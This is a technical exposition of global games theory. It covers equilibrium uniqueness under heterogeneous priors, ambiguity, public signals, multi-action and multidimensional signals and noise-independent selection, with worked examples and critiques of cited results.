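*A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (Kuhle, 2013) changes one assumption of the regime-change game. Each player still starts with a normal prior of precision α, but player i's prior has its own mean, μ_i. These means are normally distributed across players with mean μ̄ and standard deviation σ_μ. Everyone knows this distribution, so the players know how much they disagree. Each then receives a private signal x with precision β.

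A player combines the signal and the prior mean into one index,

ψ = (βx + αμ_i) / (α + β),

which is the player's estimate of θ. Two players with the same ψ behave alike, even if one has an alarming signal and a reassuring prior and the other the reverse. In a threshold equilibrium, players attack when ψ is at or below a cutoff ψ\*, and the status quo falls when θ is at or below θ\*.

The indifference condition of the standard game becomes

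Φ(√(α + β) (θ\* − ψ\*)) = c.

The share of attackers at θ\* must also be just large enough. When the status quo has strength θ, the players' estimates have mean (βθ + αμ̄)/(α + β) and standard deviation √(β + α²σ_μ²)/(α + β). Private errors contribute the β under the root, and disagreement contributes the other term. Solving the first condition for ψ\* and putting the result into the second gives

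θ\* = Φ( [α(θ\* − μ̄) + √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(1 − c)] / √(β + α²σ_μ²) ).

There is only one solution if the right-hand side never rises faster than θ\* itself. Its steepest slope is α / √(2π(β + α²σ_μ²)), so the threshold is unique for every cost and every average prior mean exactly when

√(β/α² + σ_μ²) ≥ 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

When σ_μ = 0, this is the standard common-prior condition. If σ_μ is above 0.40, the threshold is unique however precise the signals and priors are.

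Suppose c = 1/2, μ̄ = 1/2, β = 1 and α = 4. Then private errors have a standard deviation of 1 and each prior has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| σ_μ | Thresholds θ\* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.11, 0.5 and 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.36, 0.5 and 0.64 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 |

The two outer thresholds move inwards as disagreement grows, and they vanish when σ_μ reaches about 0.31.

Kuhle's explanation is that disagreement leaves fewer moderates, the players whose choice depends on what they expect others to do. In the example, suppose everyone begins to expect a threshold of 0.51 instead of 0.5, so that players with estimates up to 0.51 now attack. With a common prior, estimates are tightly bunched, and 51.6 percent of players attack a status quo of strength 0.51. That is enough to bring it down, so the expected threshold keeps rising until it reaches 0.97. When σ_μ is 0.35, fewer players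 have estimates near the cutoff. Only 50.9 percent attack, which is too few to bring down the status quo, so the expectation proves wrong.

Uniqueness arises differently here than in the standard game, where a player at the cutoff has no idea whether others have higher or lower signals. If private signals are uninformative (β = 0), every player in Kuhle's game knows exactly how many others will attack, but the threshold is still unique as long as σ_μ is above 0.40. That is a lot of disagreement, since the outcome is open only when θ is between 0 and 1. With μ̄ = 1/2 and σ_μ = 0.40, about 21 percent of players start with a prior mean outside that range.

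The remaining threshold can also differ from the standard one, which is θ\* = 0.7 when c = 0.3 and private signals are very precise. With the other numbers as before, the threshold is about 0.96 when σ_μ is 0.35, 0.68 when it is 1 and 0.54 when it is 3. As disagreement grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1/2 for any given cost, because about half the players are convinced that the status quo is weak and the other half that it is strong.

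### Adding public signals

Kuhle adds three kinds of public signal to the game. In the simplest variant, everyone sees θ plus a normal error, and the signal's precision τ is fixed. The threshold is unique if

√(β + α²σ_μ²) / (α + τ) ≥ 1/√(2π).

The public signal moves all players' estimates in the same direction and reduces the weight they give to their differing priors, so a higher τ always works against uniqueness. In the example with σ_μ = 0.35, several thresholds become possible once τ exceeds about 0.31, which corresponds to a very imprecise signal with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the public signal is as precise as the priors, uniqueness requires σ_μ to be at least 0.76. More confident priors can favour uniqueness when there is a public signal, because players then keep more of their disagreement after seeing it. Kuhle shows that raising α favours uniqueness when σ_μ² is greater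 than β/(ατ). Without a public signal, raising α always favours multiplicity.

In the second variant, the public signal is a share price. Players first trade a stock whose value depends on θ, and the price reveals part of what they know. The price's precision is β² divided by the square of the product of traders' risk aversion and the standard deviation of random trading. More precise private signals therefore raise the price's precision more than proportionally, and in the limit they bring back multiple equilibria, as they do with a common prior. If α = 4, σ_μ = 0.5 and that product is 1, the threshold is unique when the standard deviation of private errors is above about 0.86, but there can be several thresholds when it is smaller.

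In the third variant, players see a noisy measure of the attack itself before they decide. Kuhle separates two ways in which multiplicity can arise. Several thresholds may be consistent with the same observed attack, and several levels of attack may be consistent with the same fundamental and the same noise. A precise signal removes the first kind. If players imagine that others are more aggressive, they must conclude that the turnout they see comes from a stronger status quo, which makes attacking less attractive. But a precise signal also allows the second kind, because players can then coordinate on the signal. The condition for ruling this out is the same as in the first variant, with τ now determined by how much the attack reveals. (Kuhle's proposition prints it without a square that the proof requires.)

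| What players see | Very dispersed priors | Very precise private signals | Very precise public signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | Unique | Unique | – |
| Signal of fixed precision | Unique | Unique | Several equilibria |
| Share price | Unique | Several equilibria | Several equilibria |
| Size of the attack | Unique | Several equilibria | One threshold per signal, but several equilibria overall |

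Only the dispersion of priors ensures a unique equilibrium in every row, so Kuhle calls it a "robust anchor". The claim holds when σ_μ grows while the other parameters stay fixed. For any given amount of disagreement, a precise enough public signal of θ still restores multiple equilibria.

### Two camps instead of a bell curve

Kuhle interprets the result as saying that polarized populations have unique equilibria. That interpretation depends on the normal distribution, in which a larger standard deviation thins out the population near every possible cutoff. For other distributions, the same algebra shows that the threshold is unique for every cost only if the density of the prior mean plus a normal error with standard deviation √β/α never exceeds 1. A population with a large standard deviation can still violate this condition if many of its prior means are close together.

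Polarization helps make the equilibrium unique only if opinions also vary enough within each camp. Suppose that half the players have a prior mean of 0.25 and the other half a prior mean of 1.25, and let α = 4, β = 0.25 and c = 1/2. The standard deviation of the prior means is 0.5, well above the 0.40 that would ensure uniqueness if they were normally distributed, but there are still three equilibria, with thresholds at about 0.015, 0.25 and 0.485. Players in the second camp almost never attack. Those in the first share a prior, so they face much the same coordination problem as a population without any disagreement. In one equilibrium nearly all of them attack a status quo of strength 0.48, and in another hardly any do.

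Kuhle also assumes that everyone knows the distribution of priors, and suggests that they might learn it from published exchange-rate forecasts or credit ratings. Such publications reveal priors without changing them only if readers treat them as opinions. A trader who believes that the forecasters have useful information will revise their own estimate towards the average forecast, which then works like a public signal. The same forecasts could therefore favour a unique equilibrium if traders keep their own estimates, and multiple equilibria if traders revise them.

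### From threshold strategies to all strategies

Kuhle looks only for threshold equilibria, which leaves open whether players could follow some more complicated pattern. Strategic complements settle this question, because all rationalizable behaviour then lies between the largest and the smallest equilibrium. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, explains that in both of these equilibria actions move in one direction as the type rises, if players with higher types also expect others to have higher types. Van Zandt and Vives (2007), in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, prove this without assuming a common prior, and they allow types with several dimensions. In Kuhle's game a player's type has two dimensions, the signal and the prior mean, and a rise in either makes the player expect a stronger status quo and higher signals among the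 others.

The theorem concerns a finite number of players, but in a large population, repeated deletion of strategies gives the same answer directly. Guimarães and Morris (2005), in *Regime Change Global Games with Heterogeneous Players and Continuous Actions*, use this method for groups whose private signals differ in precision, and the same steps work when prior means differ. The most aggressive belief is that every status quo up to strength 1 will fall. Even with this belief, in the example with σ_μ = 0.35, only players with estimates up to 1 attack, and they can bring down a status quo no stronger than 0.89. Once everyone knows this, the limit drops to 0.83, then to 0.78, and eventually to 0.5. If players start from the least aggressive belief, the limit rises to 0.5 in the same way, so only one strategy survives. With a common prior, the two processes stop at 0.97 and 0.03.

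Guimarães and Morris also show that when players agree about θ but some are better informed than others, the usual limit on the standard deviation of private errors applies only to the average across players. For a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, that limit is 0.63. The equilibrium is therefore unique if half the players have errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the other half 0.9, although the second group on its own would not meet the condition.

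### Players who hold several priors at once

In Kuhle's model, each player is sure of their own prior. In *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, Ui (2024) instead gives all players the same set of priors, and they can't say how likely each one is to be right. For each action, a player finds the lowest expected payoff under any prior in the set, then picks the action for which this payoff is highest. This rule is called maxmin expected utility.

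Ui begins with a project that is good or bad with equal probability. It succeeds if it is good and more than two thirds of a large population invest. Investors gain 2 if it succeeds and lose 1 if it fails, and those who stay out get 0. Without further information, everyone investing is an equilibrium, and so is nobody investing. Each player then receives a private signal that is correct with probability p, where p could be anything from 1/2 to 1.

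A player with a bad signal fears that it is perfectly accurate and stays out. A player with a good signal fears that signals are worthless, in which case half the population received bad signals and is staying out. The project would then fail, so this player stays out too. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody invests, whereas both equilibria would remain if everyone knew that the signals were worthless.

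In the general model, a player may use one prior to evaluate investing and another to evaluate staying out. Ui therefore studies fictitious games in which players use a fixed pair of priors, one for each action. If every fictitious game has a single cutoff, so does the original game, and repeated deletion leads to it.

The analysis is simpler when one action is safe, meaning that its payoff is always the same. The choice of prior then doesn't affect the value of that action, and each fictitious game becomes an ordinary global game with one prior. If staying out is the safe action, the highest cutoff in the game with many priors equals the highest cutoff among all these ordinary games. If everyone used a higher cutoff, a player whose signal equaled it would expect a profit from investing under every prior. At the highest cutoff itself, investing breaks even under one prior and does at least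 as well under the others, so its lowest expected payoff is zero.

### Poor information and information of unknown quality

Players give little weight to a signal they know is poor, but if they don't know how good it is, they may give it a lot of weight when it is bad news and little when it is good news. Information known to be poor and information of unknown quality can therefore have opposite effects.

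This example uses the investment game with a large population and a common prior for θ with mean 0.55 and precision 2. Staying out is the safe action and yields 0. The cutoffs below follow from Ui's equations.

| Players' belief about signal precision β | Invest above |
|---|---|
| It is 2 | 0.36 |
| It is 1 | 0.08 |
| It is somewhere from 1 to 4 | 0.44 |

The prior slightly favours investing, so players who know that their signals are poor rely on it and invest more often. Players who don't know the quality of their signals invest less often. A signal of 0.44 is below the prior mean of 0.55, so the worst case is that the signal is precise, and players act as if β were 4.

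If the prior mean is below 1/2, both kinds of information discourage investment but leave different numbers of equilibria. In Ui's example, the prior has mean 0.4 and precision 2. When players know that β is 0.1, there are three equilibria. When they think β could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, there is only one, with a cutoff of about 12,000, so in practice nobody invests. The two equilibria with more investment disappear because players fear that signals are almost uninformative. Signals would then be so widely scattered that close to half the population would fall below any moderate cutoff and stay out, which is enough to make investing unattractive when the prior mean is 0.4.

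Ambiguity produces uniqueness by favouring the safe action, whether or not that action is risk-dominant. This effect has no counterpart in the standard theory, where only the difference between the two actions' payoffs matters. Ui's results hold only if each action's payoff separately moves in the right direction, which excludes some games that the standard theory covers.

### Currency attacks and debt crises

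Doubt about the quality of information makes a currency attack less likely but a debt crisis more likely, because the safe action differs. A speculator is sure of getting 0 by leaving the currency alone, while a creditor is sure of receiving the collateral by refusing to renew a loan.

Poor information works differently when everyone knows it is poor. *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games* (Iachan and Nenov, 2014) shows that it makes regime change more likely when the payoff from a successful attack is more sensitive to the fundamental than that from a failed attack. Currency attacks are an example, since only a successful attack pays more when the economy is weaker. Noisier signals make very weak fundamentals seem more likely to a speculator at the cutoff, which raises the expected gain from attacking. In the simplest debt model, neither payoff depends on the fundamental,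 so information that players know to be poor has no effect.

In that debt model, creditors have a flat prior, the collateral is worth λ, and a renewed loan repays 1 if the project succeeds. The project fails if the share of creditors who refuse to renew reaches its strength, θ. With a single prior, every project weaker than λ fails. Suppose that λ = 0.7 and that signal errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, but creditors think the standard deviation could be as high as 0.3. By Ui's formula, projects with strengths up to about 0.78 then fail. Those between 0.7 and 0.78 would survive if creditors were sure that their signals were not so poor. If the collateral is worth less than half of the full repayment, extra projects fail instead when creditors think their signals might be very precise.

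Ui illustrates this with the months before Thailand floated the baht in July 1997, when the central bank hid its loss of reserves by selling dollars in the forward market. Ui's model implies that speculators would have attacked more heavily, and the baht would have floated earlier, if they had known the true level of reserves. The timing is consistent with the model, but it does not show that ambiguity was the cause, because speculators who held one prior and overestimated the reserves would also have held back.

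The strength of these effects depends on how cautious players are. Maxmin players give all the weight to the worst prior in the set, however implausible it is. Ui expects weaker effects if players average over the priors and give extra weight to the bad ones, but leaves that case for later work. In the example with a cutoff of 12,000, a possible precision of 0.0001 keeps everyone from investing, and players who gave that possibility little weight would have much less reason to stay out.

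## Signals about many payoffs, or many actions: two cases where uniqueness survives

In all the games so far, players are unsure about one number, θ. Two firms that must each adopt a technical standard may be unsure about many, including what each standard would earn each firm. Most of these games also have only two actions, but a lender can often choose among several kinds of loan. Limit uniqueness still holds when either extension is made on its own. With more actions, however, which equilibrium remains can depend on the noise.

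### A signal about all eight payoffs

A game with two players and two actions has four outcomes, and so eight payoffs. Van Damme and Carlsson already allowed players to be unsure about all eight. Morris and Shin describe a version in which the payoffs come from a smooth distribution that covers every combination, and each player sees all of them with small, bounded errors. If the payoffs form a coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is again the only one left as the errors shrink to zero.

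Suppose the true payoffs are these, with firm 1's first:

| | Firm 2 adopts A | Firm 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 adopts A** | 9, 7 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm 1 adopts B** | 5, 5 | 6, 8 |

Both firms adopting A is one equilibrium, and both adopting B is another. The eight payoffs matter only through four differences, which are the losses each firm would suffer by deviating alone from each equilibrium.

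| Equilibrium | Firm 1's loss | Firm 2's loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt A | 9 − 5 = 4 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 20 |
| Both adopt B | 6 − 0 = 6 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 18 |

The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, so both firms adopt A. The simpler test, which assumes even odds, doesn't work here because firm 1 would then choose B and firm 2 would choose A.

Firm 1 prefers A if it believes firm 2 will adopt A with a probability of at least 6/(4 + 6) = 0.6. Firm 2 needs a probability of only 3/(5 + 3) = 0.375. As Oyama shows, A has the larger product exactly when these two probabilities add up to less than one, and here they add up to 0.975.

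To see why this sum decides the outcome even with eight-dimensional signals, suppose that deletion has already shown that both firms adopt A in some region of the signal space. When errors are tiny, the edge of this region is nearly flat at the scale of the errors, so an error along the edge doesn't change which side a signal is on. Only the distance from the edge matters, and that is a single number, so the rule for one-dimensional signals applies. When each firm is at its own edge, the probabilities they assign to the other adopting A add up to one. The two edges can lie a fraction of an error apart, so that firm 1's probability is 0.61 and firm 2's is 0.39. Each probability is higher than that firm needs to adopt A, so both firms also adopt A slightly beyond their edges, and the region grows. It can keep growing until it reaches payoffs at which the two required probabilities add up to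 one.

In MIT slides from 2016, Yildiz states the condition for payoffs that depend on any number of unknown variables. Action A is the only one that survives at a given point if a continuous path leads from that point to one where A is dominant, and A is risk-dominant along the whole path. In the example, steadily raising what both firms earn from A traces such a path.

Most other features of the payoffs make no difference. If firm 1 earned 10 more whenever firm 2 adopted B, the firms' joint payoff would be 24 when both adopt B and 16 when both adopt A. They would still adopt A, because the extra 10 doesn't depend on firm 1's own choice. But if firm 2's loss from deviating at A fell from 5 to 4.4, the product of the two firms' deviation losses at A would fall to 17.6, and both firms would adopt B.

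The rule applies only to coordination games. Any two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria is one, if necessary after relabeling one player's actions. The rule doesn't apply to matching pennies, where player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. When both show heads, player 1 would lose 2 by deviating but player 2 would gain 2, so the product is −4. It is also −4 when both show tails, so the rule would give a tie between two outcomes that aren't equilibria.

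Deletion also stops before reaching a unique action in matching pennies. If player 1 shows heads in some region, player 2 wants to show tails near the region's edge, which gives player 1 a reason to show tails there too, so heads can't spread. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, proves that when errors are symmetric, such cycles of best replies can leave several rationalizable actions, however small the errors are.

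### Many players and actions, with a signal about one number

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner keep θ a single number but allow any number of players and actions. Their theorem requires strategic complements and dominance regions at both ends. It also requires that payoffs change continuously with θ and that the gain from moving to a higher action rises with θ at a rate that never falls below some positive number.

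Each player sees θ plus an independent, bounded error, and the prior can be any continuous distribution that extends into both dominance regions. As the errors shrink, all surviving strategies converge to a single one, in which each player's action rises in steps as the signal rises. In the limit, the players play an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows θ, except at the finitely many values of θ where some player's action jumps.

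The proof starts with a flat prior and lets each player's payoff depend directly on the player's own signal. Deletion leaves a highest and a lowest strategy for each player. Both are step functions of the signal, and the highest one steps up at lower signals. If they differ, the proof shifts all the lowest strategies left by the smallest distance d that puts each one at or above the same player's highest strategy everywhere. For at least one player, a step in the shifted strategy then coincides with the same step in the highest strategy, so that player takes this step at some signal x in the highest strategy and at x + d in the original lowest one.

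Under a flat prior, this player has the same beliefs about how far away other players' signals are at both signals. At x, the player therefore expects others to take actions no higher than at x + d, and expects θ to be lower by d. A player who is only just willing to take the step at x + d would strictly prefer not to take it at x. This is a contradiction unless d is zero, so the two strategies coincide. Other priors make little difference once the errors are small, so all equilibria must then be close to the one just found.

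### Why the choice of θ doesn't affect the selection

An economist who wants to apply this theorem to a particular game has to choose a family of games, indexed by θ, that includes it. In a model of a debt crisis, θ could be the firm's cash flow, the interest rate or the value of its assets. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that this choice does not affect which equilibrium is selected. Given the distribution of the errors, the equilibrium selected at a given value of θ depends only on the payoffs at that value, so being close to the lower dominance region does not bias the selection towards low actions.

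Their proof replaces the family of games with a single test game, in which the signal errors have a fixed size. Each player's lowest action is dominant at signals below 0, and payoffs at signals of 0 or above are exactly those of the game in question. In the test game's highest equilibrium, actions rise in steps with the signal until they reach the highest equilibrium that the global game can select. A mirror-image test game, which starts from the highest actions, gives the lowest equilibrium that the global game can select. For any given noise distribution, the two test games give the same equilibrium for all games with strategic complements except a set of measure zero.

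This also helps with regime-change games, where payoffs often don't change with θ except for a jump when the status quo falls. The assumptions of Frankel, Morris and Pauzner rule out such payoffs. Basteck and colleagues show that the test still gives the right answer if the two versions agree and the selection doesn't jump at that value of θ.

### A game in which the noise decides

The same test shows how the shape of the errors can matter. An example is a symmetric game with two players and four actions, 0 to 3. The table gives the gain from each step up.

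| Step | Gain | Loss otherwise | The gain requires the other player to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 or 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1, 2 or 3 |

The three steps are worth taking if their requirements hold with probabilities of at least 0.3, 0.3 and 0.83, respectively. If the payoffs are common knowledge, the game has two equilibria without randomization, one in which both players take 0 and one in which both take 3.

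In the test, players move up to 3 if there are three signal cutoffs, one for each step, at which every step is worth taking. Suppose first that the errors are normal and that the cutoffs are half a standard deviation apart, using the standard deviation of the difference between the two players' signals. A player at the first cutoff then sees a 31 percent chance that the other's signal is above the second, and a player at the second sees the same chance that the other's is above the third. A player at the third cutoff sees an 84 percent chance that the other's signal is above the first. All three steps are worth taking, so both players take 3.

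Now suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails. The first two steps still require neighbouring cutoffs to be close enough that a player at one gives a 30 percent chance to the other player being above the next. But a player at the third cutoff can then give at most an 81 percent chance to the other being above the first, which is too little for the last step. Skipping an action doesn't help, so both players take 0. (The theorem requires bounded errors, but cutting off either distribution far out in the tails doesn't change the result.) The equilibrium is unique under either distribution, but which equilibrium it is depends on the distribution.

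With four actions, there are two gaps between the cutoffs but three probabilities to match. Once the gaps fix two of the probabilities, the shape of the error distribution determines the third. With three actions, there is only one gap and one probability, so a different error distribution can produce the same beliefs if the gap adjusts.

### Games in which the noise doesn't matter

Basteck and colleagues collect what is known about games with strategic complements of different sizes:

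| | 2 actions each | 3 actions each | 4 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 2 players | Never depends on noise | Never depends on noise | Can depend |
| Symmetric, 3 or more players | Never depends on noise | Can depend | Can depend |
| Asymmetric, 2 players | Never depends on noise | Can depend | Can depend |
| Asymmetric, 3 or more players | Can depend | Can depend | Can depend |

They add the case of two players, one with two actions and the other with any number, such as a government deciding whether to build a road and a firm choosing the size of its plant. The noise never matters in this case, because the firm's cutoffs can adjust separately to keep all the relevant beliefs the same.

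In symmetric games with two actions, the noise doesn't matter even when some players are much better informed than others. Morris and Shin give an example with three players. Take the case in which investing pays θ if both others invest, θ − 0.2 if one does and θ − 1 if neither does. The Laplacian belief, which makes all three cases equally likely, gives a cutoff of 0.4. If players 1 and 2 have far more precise signals than player 3, nobody at the cutoff actually holds this belief:

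| Player at the cutoff | Both others invest | One invests | Neither invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

Investing still breaks even at 0.4 for every player. The three players' beliefs again average to a probability of one third for each case.

Larger games can also select the same equilibrium under any noise if their payoffs meet certain conditions. One such condition generalizes risk dominance. Suppose each player i is willing to play a given equilibrium when the others do so with probability at least pᵢ. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the global game selects that equilibrium.

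Another condition uses a potential, a single function of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. In the two-player investment game, the potential is 0 if neither invests, θ − 1 if one does and 2θ − 1 if both do. When θ is above 1/2, the standard cutoff, the potential is highest if both invest. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that the equilibrium that maximizes a looser kind of potential is selected under any noise, provided each player's payoff is concave in the player's own action.

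These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Basteck and Daniëls (2011), in *Every symmetric 3×3 global game of strategic complementarities has noise-independent selection*, show that the selected equilibrium does not depend on the noise in any symmetric game with two players, three actions and strategic complementarities. Honda (2011), in *Noise-independent selection in global games and monotone potential maximizer*, found a game of this kind in which even a more general kind of potential does not identify the selected equilibrium.

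Noise-independence is also weaker than robustness to every small change in beliefs. In *On the relationship between robustness to incomplete information and noise-independent selection*, Oyama and Takahashi (2011) show that a symmetric three-action game may have no equilibrium that is robust in the sense of Kajii and Morris. Global games assume that errors are independent of θ, which excludes some of the changes that a robust equilibrium must withstand.

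### Splitting a game into smaller ones

Basteck and colleagues also offer a practical method for games with many actions, which is to split the actions into neighbouring ranges and solve each smaller game separately. If every smaller game below some action profile selects its upper end, and every one above it selects its lower end, the whole game selects that profile. If noise doesn't matter in any of the smaller games, it doesn't matter in the whole game either.

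In one of their examples, three lenders decide whether to refinance a firm. A lender who refuses keeps 1. An unsecured loan returns 2 if both others lend, 2/3 if one does and nothing if neither does. If these three cases are equally likely, the loan returns 8/9 on average, which is less than 1, so nobody lends.

Now the firm also offers secured loans. These repay 2/3 if neither of the others lends, 3/2 if both lend and at least one of their loans is unsecured, and 4/3 in all other cases. If lenders can only refuse or make a secured loan, the secured loan repays 10/9 on average, so they lend. If they can only choose between the two loans, the unsecured one repays 14/9 on average and the secured one 13/9, so they choose the unsecured one. Because lenders choose the higher action in both smaller games, all three make unsecured loans when they have all three options. The availability of the secured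 loan makes unsecured lending less risky, even though nobody uses it.

The method also solves games in which output depends on the least effort anyone makes. Each player has a ratio, which is the cost of one more unit of effort divided by the benefit if everyone provides it. Players move up a level if these ratios add up to less than one. Three players with ratios of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 move up, but they would not if a fourth player with a ratio of 0.2 joined them.

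The method is inconclusive when the smaller games point in conflicting directions. In the four-action game above, the first two steps point down and the last points up, so the equilibrium selected may depend on the noise.

An experiment casts doubt on some of these predictions. Heinemann (2015), in *Deriving the Global Game Selection in Games with many Actions*, had groups of twelve people choose between a safe payment of 34 and a product that paid more if others adopted it. Each group contained four types of player, some of whom needed more adopters than others. In one game, splitting by type predicts that nobody adopts. Raising every payoff from adoption by 3 changes the prediction to everyone adopting. Adoptions rose from 10 out of 48 to 26, but in the second game all 12 players of the keenest type adopted and only 3 of the 12 most reluctant. The players received no feedback between games,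 so they had little chance to learn what others would do.

### Many actions and many dimensions together

Morris and Shin expected the theorem of Frankel, Morris and Pauzner to extend easily to signals with many dimensions, given suitable changes to its assumptions. Oury (2013), in *Noise-independent selection in multidimensional global games*, partly confirms this by showing that if one-dimensional signals select an equilibrium whatever the noise, many-dimensional signals select it too. This result does not cover games in which the selection depends on the noise, and Veiel notes that Oury also found a game with strategic complements in which limit uniqueness fails when signals gain a second dimension.

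## Many actions and many-dimensional signals: where uniqueness fails

Limit uniqueness can fail when a game has more than two actions and its signals have more than one dimension, as Oury's counterexample shows. Oury also proves that if a selection doesn't depend on the noise when signals are one-dimensional, it still holds when they have more dimensions. Uniqueness can therefore fail only in games, like the counterexample, where the noise already affects the selection with one-dimensional signals.

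### Errors that differ by direction

The four-action game in which the outcome depends on the noise distribution suggests how a second signal dimension can make uniqueness fail. With one-dimensional signals, both players take action 3 if the errors are normal and action 0 if they follow a Cauchy distribution.

Suppose signals have two dimensions, with normal errors in the first and Cauchy errors in the second. Consider an edge between a region of signals where players take action 3 and a region where they take action 0. As in two-action games, only the errors in the direction perpendicular to the edge matter. If that direction is the first dimension, the errors are normal and the region of 3 grows. If it is the second, the errors are Cauchy and the region of 0 grows, even though the payoffs are the same.

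With one-dimensional signals and a given noise distribution, the payoffs at a point determine which equilibrium players choose there. With multidimensional signals, their choice also depends on the orientation of the boundary between regions where players choose different equilibria, and hence on payoffs elsewhere. Noise-independent games avoid this problem because the same region expands whatever the distribution of errors across the boundary.

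### Signals as small rotations

Veiel tries to determine exactly which games have limit uniqueness. The model has two players, any finite number of actions, and signals about every payoff. If each player has four actions, there are 16 outcomes and so 32 payoffs.

Veiel first scales every payoff table so that the squares of its entries add up to one. This leaves every best reply unchanged, since it multiplies all payoffs by the same positive number. Each table is then a point on a sphere. One point is drawn at random, and each player sees it after a small random rotation. Players treat their own payoffs in the table they see as exact, so they are unsure only about what the other player sees.

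In the usual model, players see the payoffs plus an error, so an error of a given size matters less when payoffs are large. In the rotation model, a rotation of a given size creates the same uncertainty everywhere on the sphere. The sphere also has finite area, so a uniform prior over it is a proper probability distribution. Veiel shows that the two models make the same predictions as the noise vanishes.

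The main restriction is that the noise must be symmetric. Both players' rotations have the same distribution, and the probability of a rotation depends on its size but not its direction.

### Better response cycles

A better response cycle is a closed loop of action profiles in which players take turns making a change that raises their own payoff. Veiel gives this example, with the row player's payoff first:

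| | Column a | Column b | Column c | Column d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row a** | 9, 7 | 4, 4 | 3, −1 | −1, −6 |
| **Row b** | 8, 6 | 7, 7 | 10, 3 | 7, −1 |
| **Row c** | 4, 8 | 10, 10 | 16, 7 | 14, 4 |
| **Row d** | 0, 4 | 8, 10 | 15, 15 | 15, 19 |

If the payoffs are common knowledge, the game has three pure-strategy equilibria: (a, a), (c, b) and (d, d), where the row player's action comes first. The game is supermodular, because moving to a later letter becomes more attractive when the other player does so. It is also quasi-concave, which means a player's payoff against any given action rises to a single peak and then falls.

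Suppose that play starts at (b, a). The following six moves lead back to the same point:

| Move | Player who moves | Change | Other player's action | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Column | a to b | b | 6 to 7 |
| 2 | Row | b to d | b | 7 to 8 |
| 3 | Column | b to c | d | 10 to 15 |
| 4 | Row | d to c | c | 15 to 16 |
| 5 | Column | c to a | c | 7 to 8 |
| 6 | Row | c to b | a | 4 to 8 |

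Some of these moves are improvements but not best replies. In move 2, the row player gains 1 by switching to d but would gain 3 by switching to c. If both players always chose their best reply, play would go from (b, a) to (b, b) and then to (c, b), where it would stop. In a strictly supermodular game, a player's best reply never falls when the other player's action rises, so alternating best replies can't form a cycle.

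The cycle exists because the players rank mistakes differently. When the column player chooses b, the row player's best action is c, and going one step too far (8) is better than stopping one step short (7). When the row player chooses c, the column player's best action is b, and stopping one step short (8) is better than going one step too far (7).

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved that a game has no such cycles exactly when it has a generalized ordinal potential. This is a single function of both players' actions that rises whenever either player makes an improving move. The game in the example has no such function, because the function would have to rise six times and end at its starting value.

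### Veiel's theorem

Veiel proves that limit uniqueness holds on an open set of quasi-concave supermodular games exactly when none of these games has a best-reply closed set containing a risk-dominant better response cycle.

A best-reply closed set consists of some actions for each player. If a player is sure that the other will choose from the set, then all of that player's best replies are in the set. Every action in the set is also a best reply to some such belief.

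This condition rules out cycles that players would never get into. For example, suppose we delete row a and column d from the table. All six moves of the cycle are still possible, but the row player now always does better with c than with d, so d is no longer a best reply. Once row d is also deleted, the column player always prefers b and the row player then chooses c, so only (c, b) survives despite the cycle. In the full game, every action is a best reply to some belief, so the full set of actions is best-reply closed and the cycle satisfies the condition.

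A cycle is risk-dominant if two probabilities, one for each player, add up to at most one. Each is the smallest probability that the player can assign to the other's actions in the cycle and still have a best reply in it, whatever the player believes about which of the remaining actions the other might take.

In the example, the cycle uses rows b, c and d and columns a, b and c. If the row player is certain that the column player will choose column d, which is outside the cycle, the best reply is row d, which is in the cycle. If the column player is certain of row a, which is also outside the cycle, the best reply is column a, which is in the cycle. Both probabilities are therefore zero, and the cycle is risk-dominant.

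Veiel uses mixed beliefs instead and names b as the best reply in both cases, but b is not the best reply in either case. If columns a and d are equally likely, the row player gets 9 from c and 7.5 from b. If rows a and c are equally likely, the column player gets 7.5 from a and 7 from b. The conclusion doesn't change, because c for the row player and a for the column player are both in the cycle.

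By Veiel's theorem, limit uniqueness should therefore fail near this payoff table.

### A conflict with Oury's theorem

However, one-dimensional signals select (c, b) in this game whatever the noise. Splitting the game into two smaller ones at (c, b) shows this.

In the lower game, the row player chooses among a, b and c, and the column player chooses between a and b. The row player is willing to move from a to b if the column player chooses b with probability at least 1/4, and from b to c if that probability is at least 4/7. Since the two players' probabilities at their cutoffs add up to one, a column player at the cutoff believes that the row player takes a with probability 1/4, b with probability 9/28 and c with probability 3/7. The expected gain from moving up to b is

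−3 × 1/4 + 1 × 9/28 + 2 × 3/7 = 3/7.

Since this is positive, both players move up to (c, b).

In the upper game, the row player chooses between c and d, and the column player chooses among b, c and d. A row player at the cutoff believes that the column player takes b with probability 3/8, c with probability 3/56 and d with probability 4/7. The expected gain from moving up to d is

−2 × 3/8 − 1 × 3/56 + 1 × 4/7 = −13/56.

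Since this is negative, both players stay at (c, b).

In each of the smaller games, one player has only two actions, so the shape of the noise doesn't matter in either of them, and therefore doesn't matter in the whole game. By Oury's theorem, (c, b) is then also the only outcome that remains with many-dimensional signals. If Oury's theorem is right, Veiel's claim about this table is wrong, even though Veiel cites the theorem and describes the two results as consistent.

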